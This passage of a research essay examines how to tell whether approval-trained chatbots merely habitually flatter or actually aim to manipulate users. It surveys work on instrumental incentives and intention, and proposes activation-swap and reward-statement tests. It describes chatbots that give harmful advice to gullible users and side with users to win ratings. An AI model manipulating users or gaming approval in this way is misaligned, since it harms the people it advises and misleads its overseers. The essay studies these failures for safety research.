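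The original theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, but chatbots don't observe users' minds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose actions partly at random. It also weakens the generality requirement, so goals that combine just two subgoals are enough.

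Neither version of the theorem covers the assistant that takes sides on Monday, because it has learned only one habit, which happens to earn approval, and couldn't lead users to the opposite view if asked. The theorem also recovers the predictive model from the choices an agent makes when given different goals. This shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that a probe could read it from any particular layer.

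### Effect, disposition and aim

An assistant's effect on people depends on them as much as on the model, so Carroll and colleagues defined influence by comparing a person's path with the path she would have followed under a do-nothing policy. No measurement inside the model can replace that comparison, but internal measurements can help researchers make it. Kirk and colleagues, for example, steered a chatbot's warmth and then measured the effect on its users.

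A disposition is a tendency to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a chatbot can be disposed to encourage gamblers even if no gambler ever writes to it. The disposition belongs to the model together with any notes it reads, so something in the model or the notes must account for it. Internal measurements could be useful here because they might reveal, for example, that a chatbot responds to signs of loneliness even when no benchmark includes a lonely user.

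Identifying a model's aim requires knowing why it gives a reply. Two assistants might both side with a woman against her brother, one because training made agreement its usual response to family quarrels, and the other because its computation includes a prediction that siding with her will win her approval. Internal measurements could distinguish them by showing whether such a prediction exists and whether changing it changes the advice.

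The training loop can explain the effects on users' values, but a learned disposition to influence users does leave a trace inside the model. It is still unclear whether training on approval also gives the model aims.

An aim may be hard to recognize even if it exists. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may use different concepts from people, so that its planning doesn't look like planning to influence a mind. For example, a chatbot might compute a single score for how well a conversation is going, combining the user's mood, her opinions and the tone of her messages. A researcher looking for a representation of her opinions could find nothing, even though raising the score would in practice mean changing her opinions.

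The same paper cites two encouraging precedents. Agents trained to play capture-the-flag had activity patterns that corresponded to facts such as the status of the flag, and language models trained on transcripts of a board game seemed to keep track of the board. Researchers could check these findings against the true state of the game, but nobody has an equally reliable record of what a user values.

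It is also unclear how much intent manipulation requires. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone without being aware of any intent to do so, as long as they pursue some goal and are reckless about the means. On that view, an assistant that aimed only at thumbs-ups could manipulate the woman without representing her values.

### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a simple causal definition, under which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes.

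By this definition, the assistant in the Monday example has an instrumental goal to convince people who live alone, since it can convince them and gets higher ratings when they are convinced. But the definition depends only on the world and the reward. It would apply equally to an assistant with no internal representation of whether anyone was convinced, so it can't establish whether the assistant aims to convince people.

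*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea precise by defining it as a property of the training set-up. In its example, a system chooses posts for a user and earns reward from her clicks. The posts affect her opinions, and both affect what she clicks. To isolate the role of her opinions, we can imagine that she sees the usual post but holds the opinions that some other post would have given her. If this would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the set-up contains an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

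They prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when a chain of causes leads from the system's decision, through the user's opinions, to the reward. In the quarrel example, this criterion distinguishes the two histories that can't be told apart from the finished weights. In one, always giving one-sided replies earns 70% average approval on Tuesday across all users. Approval would be 60% if users received the same replies but kept the views that a balanced reply would have left them with, so there is an incentive to influence their views. In the other, users merely enjoy being agreed with. Their views don't affect the ratings, so there is no such incentive. The analysis requires facts about users and ratings, but no access to the model.

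However, it requires knowing those facts, and the diagram alone doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The definition is also narrower than that of the influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' formal models, because it leaves out changes that are only side effects.

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. They would train that model on posts offered one at a time, so that it didn't learn the effects of earlier posts. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, but its posts could still change them as a by-product. An auditor who found no incentive to change opinions therefore couldn't conclude that the system had no effect on them.

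A system's objective may also not determine what it does after training. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender whose user likes either comedy or drama and will watch anything that matches her taste or is addictive. The recommender knows her taste and gets a reward of 1 if she watches. It can get this reward by always showing her what she likes or by always showing her addictive content. Both policies are optimal, so a researcher can't infer from the objective which one training produced.

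### When an outcome is the reason for an action

Ward and colleagues define intention by an agent's reasons for acting. Suppose a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys his neighbour's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to receive it anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect, even if he foresaw it.

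In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, and O an outcome that π causes. The agent intends O if, for some π̂,

expected reward of π ≤ expected reward of π̂ when O happens anyway,

and if guaranteeing anything less than O would not be enough. The full definition also allows several outcomes to be intended together, and lets an agent intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

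Suppose a one-sided reply to a user on Monday has an expected reward of 0.8 on Tuesday, and a balanced reply has 0.6. If she were going to be convinced anyway, the balanced reply would also earn 0.8. The one-sided reply has the higher expected reward only because it convinces her, so convincing her is the reason for giving it. Suppose the expected rewards are the same for a second user, but her ratings depend only on how pleasant Monday's reply was. The one-sided reply may convince her too, but the balanced reply would still earn 0.6 even if she were certain to be convinced. Her conviction is then a side effect.

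These calculations assume that the assistant has correct facts about its users. Ward and colleagues apply the definition to the agent's own model of the world, because people can't intend effects that they don't know they can cause. An assistant that has only a habit of taking sides has no model in which convincing users raises its ratings. It therefore doesn't intend to convince anybody, even though the habit arose in training because it convinced people.

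### Changing the circumstances to test for an aim

Nobody can easily read how a language model represents the world, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. Researchers guarantee the outcome and see whether the system behaves differently. For influence on users, they would check whether a model changes its behaviour when the influence would no longer bring it any reward.

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows why training rewards aren't enough to answer this. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they placed the coin in front of the agent instead, it carried on to the end of the level, so it was not going there just to collect the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

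A chatbot trained on approval could resemble either agent. If agreement almost always wins approval in training, the chatbot may learn only to agree. If some users reward agreement, others reward frankness, and no simple cue distinguishes them, it is more likely to learn to pursue approval itself. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that training on a more varied group of users could make the chatbot more likely to develop such an aim.

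Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model said to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help. In another trial, they instructed the model to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead.

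A further trial had a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognized them all along, and the added words made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed may also change something else.

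They prove that the test agrees with their definition if the system acts optimally in all circumstances and abandons the alternative policy only for a strictly higher reward. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be informative, but concede that it's unclear how far language models meet such conditions. A chatbot that has learned to agree out of habit will often keep agreeing when agreement is no longer rewarded. The test detects this failure to adapt, but it can't show whether the habit began as an aim.

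As of 2026, a model's written reasoning can give useful clues to its aims, but researchers can't assume that it is a complete or accurate account of how the model reached its reply. Williams and colleagues speculate that their chatbots had absorbed the justifications they gave to users and were repeating them in the scratchpad. Written reasoning is probably most useful for suggesting experiments. If a scratchpad mentions keeping the user coming back, researchers can tell the model that the user will never return and see whether its advice changes.

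### Three tests and their predictions

A model with a blanket habit gives influencing replies to everyone, so whom it changes depends only on the training loop and the audience. A model with a cued habit gives these replies when it detects some feature of the user, such as a liking for red. A model with an aim gives them because it predicts that they will win approval, perhaps by changing the user. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues had at least a cued habit.

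| Test | Blanket habit | Cued habit | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the internal representation of the user's traits | Advice stays the same | Advice follows the cue from training | Advice follows any trait that changes her predicted reaction |
| Compare activations before and after training | Similar shift for all users | Extra shift for users who show the cue | Extra shift that tracks the user's predicted reaction |
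| Change what the model is told she will reward | Advice stays the same | Advice stays the same while the cue is present | Advice changes with the reward |

Researchers would swap a representation by running the model on two conversations that differ only in a user's traits, then copying part of the activations from one run into the other. Williams and colleagues have already written suitable pairs, such as the two versions of Mateo, the man who wanted to control his temper. Copying a whole layer would reproduce the other reply, so researchers would have to copy something small, such as a single direction, and check that the model still discussed the right problem.

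In a hypothetical example, the trained model gives harmful advice to the gullible Mateo 80% of the time and to the independent Mateo 5% of the time. If swapping one direction raises the independent Mateo's rate to 65%, that direction accounts for (65 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 80%, of the difference. The researchers should also make the same swap in the original model. If the advice hardly changes there, feedback training probably created the connection between the trait and the advice.

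The favourite-colour version could help distinguish a cue from a wider model of the user, because its notes never mentioned gullibility. Researchers could introduce people who like blue but seem gullible. If only the colour representation affects the advice, the model has learned a narrow cue. If swapping in a representation of gullibility also produces harmful advice, the model has linked that advice to something closer to how the person will react. This would suggest that the model has an aim but wouldn't prove it, because gullibility could itself be a cue.

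For the comparison of activations, researchers would run both models on the same texts and record activations at the end of the user's message, before any reply could give the answer away. The quantity of interest is

D = (h_after − h_before for gameable users) − (h_after − h_before for other users),

where each h is an average activation. Suppose that training moves activations along a sycophancy direction from 0.2 to 0.5 for most users, but from 0.2 to 0.9 for gameable ones. The general shift is 0.3 and D is 0.4. A blanket habit predicts a D close to zero, while a cued habit or an aim predicts a clear difference.

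Even if a trained model represents gullibility, training may not have given it an aim of influencing users, since it may have represented gullibility before. Carroll and colleagues mention evidence, which other researchers dispute, that language models learn from ordinary text to represent the hidden states of the people who wrote it. If the model does have such an aim, its activations after training should contain a forecast of how the particular user will respond to each possible reply, and changing that forecast should change the advice.

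Researchers could test the training-loop view more directly by training two copies of a model, one on simulated users whose standards can change and one on simulated users whose standards stay fixed. They would adjust the fixed users' ratings so that each kind of reply earned the same average reward in both runs. If influence exists only in the loop, the two copies should differ no more than repeated runs of the same training do. They should differ consistently if learning from users who change leaves its own trace in the model.

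These comparisons could easily produce false discoveries, as the pilot by Aamir and Bin Adil did, but the safeguards from that pilot would also work well here. Researchers would hold out whole users rather than single messages, repeat the analysis with shuffled labels, and confirm that the method can detect a known difference. A negative result would still not rule out representations that no single direction can capture.

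The remaining test changes what the model is told about the reward. Researchers could tell it that the user gives a thumbs-up only to frank advice, or that she has already submitted her rating. A model acting out of habit should behave as before if the cue is still present. A model that aims at approval should become frank in the first case and has no reason to flatter her in the second.

A different statement could show whether changing her opinion is part of the model's aim. Suppose the model is told that nothing it says will affect her opinion of her brother. It should stop taking her side if it had been doing so to convince her, but continue if it had been doing so because people enjoy agreement, since agreement would still earn a thumbs-up.

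A model may, however, take such statements as requests. Most assistants will be franker with someone who is said to like frankness, whether or not they aim at approval. The original model therefore has to receive the same statements, and only a larger change in the trained model would be evidence that feedback training made it aim at approval. The C-4 trial is a reason to phrase each statement in several ways and to include irrelevant statements of similar length.

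Researchers could run all three tests on simulated users, without exposing real people to a manipulative chatbot. Williams and colleagues have published their code, and their main model has only 8 billion parameters, so a university group could probably afford the tests.
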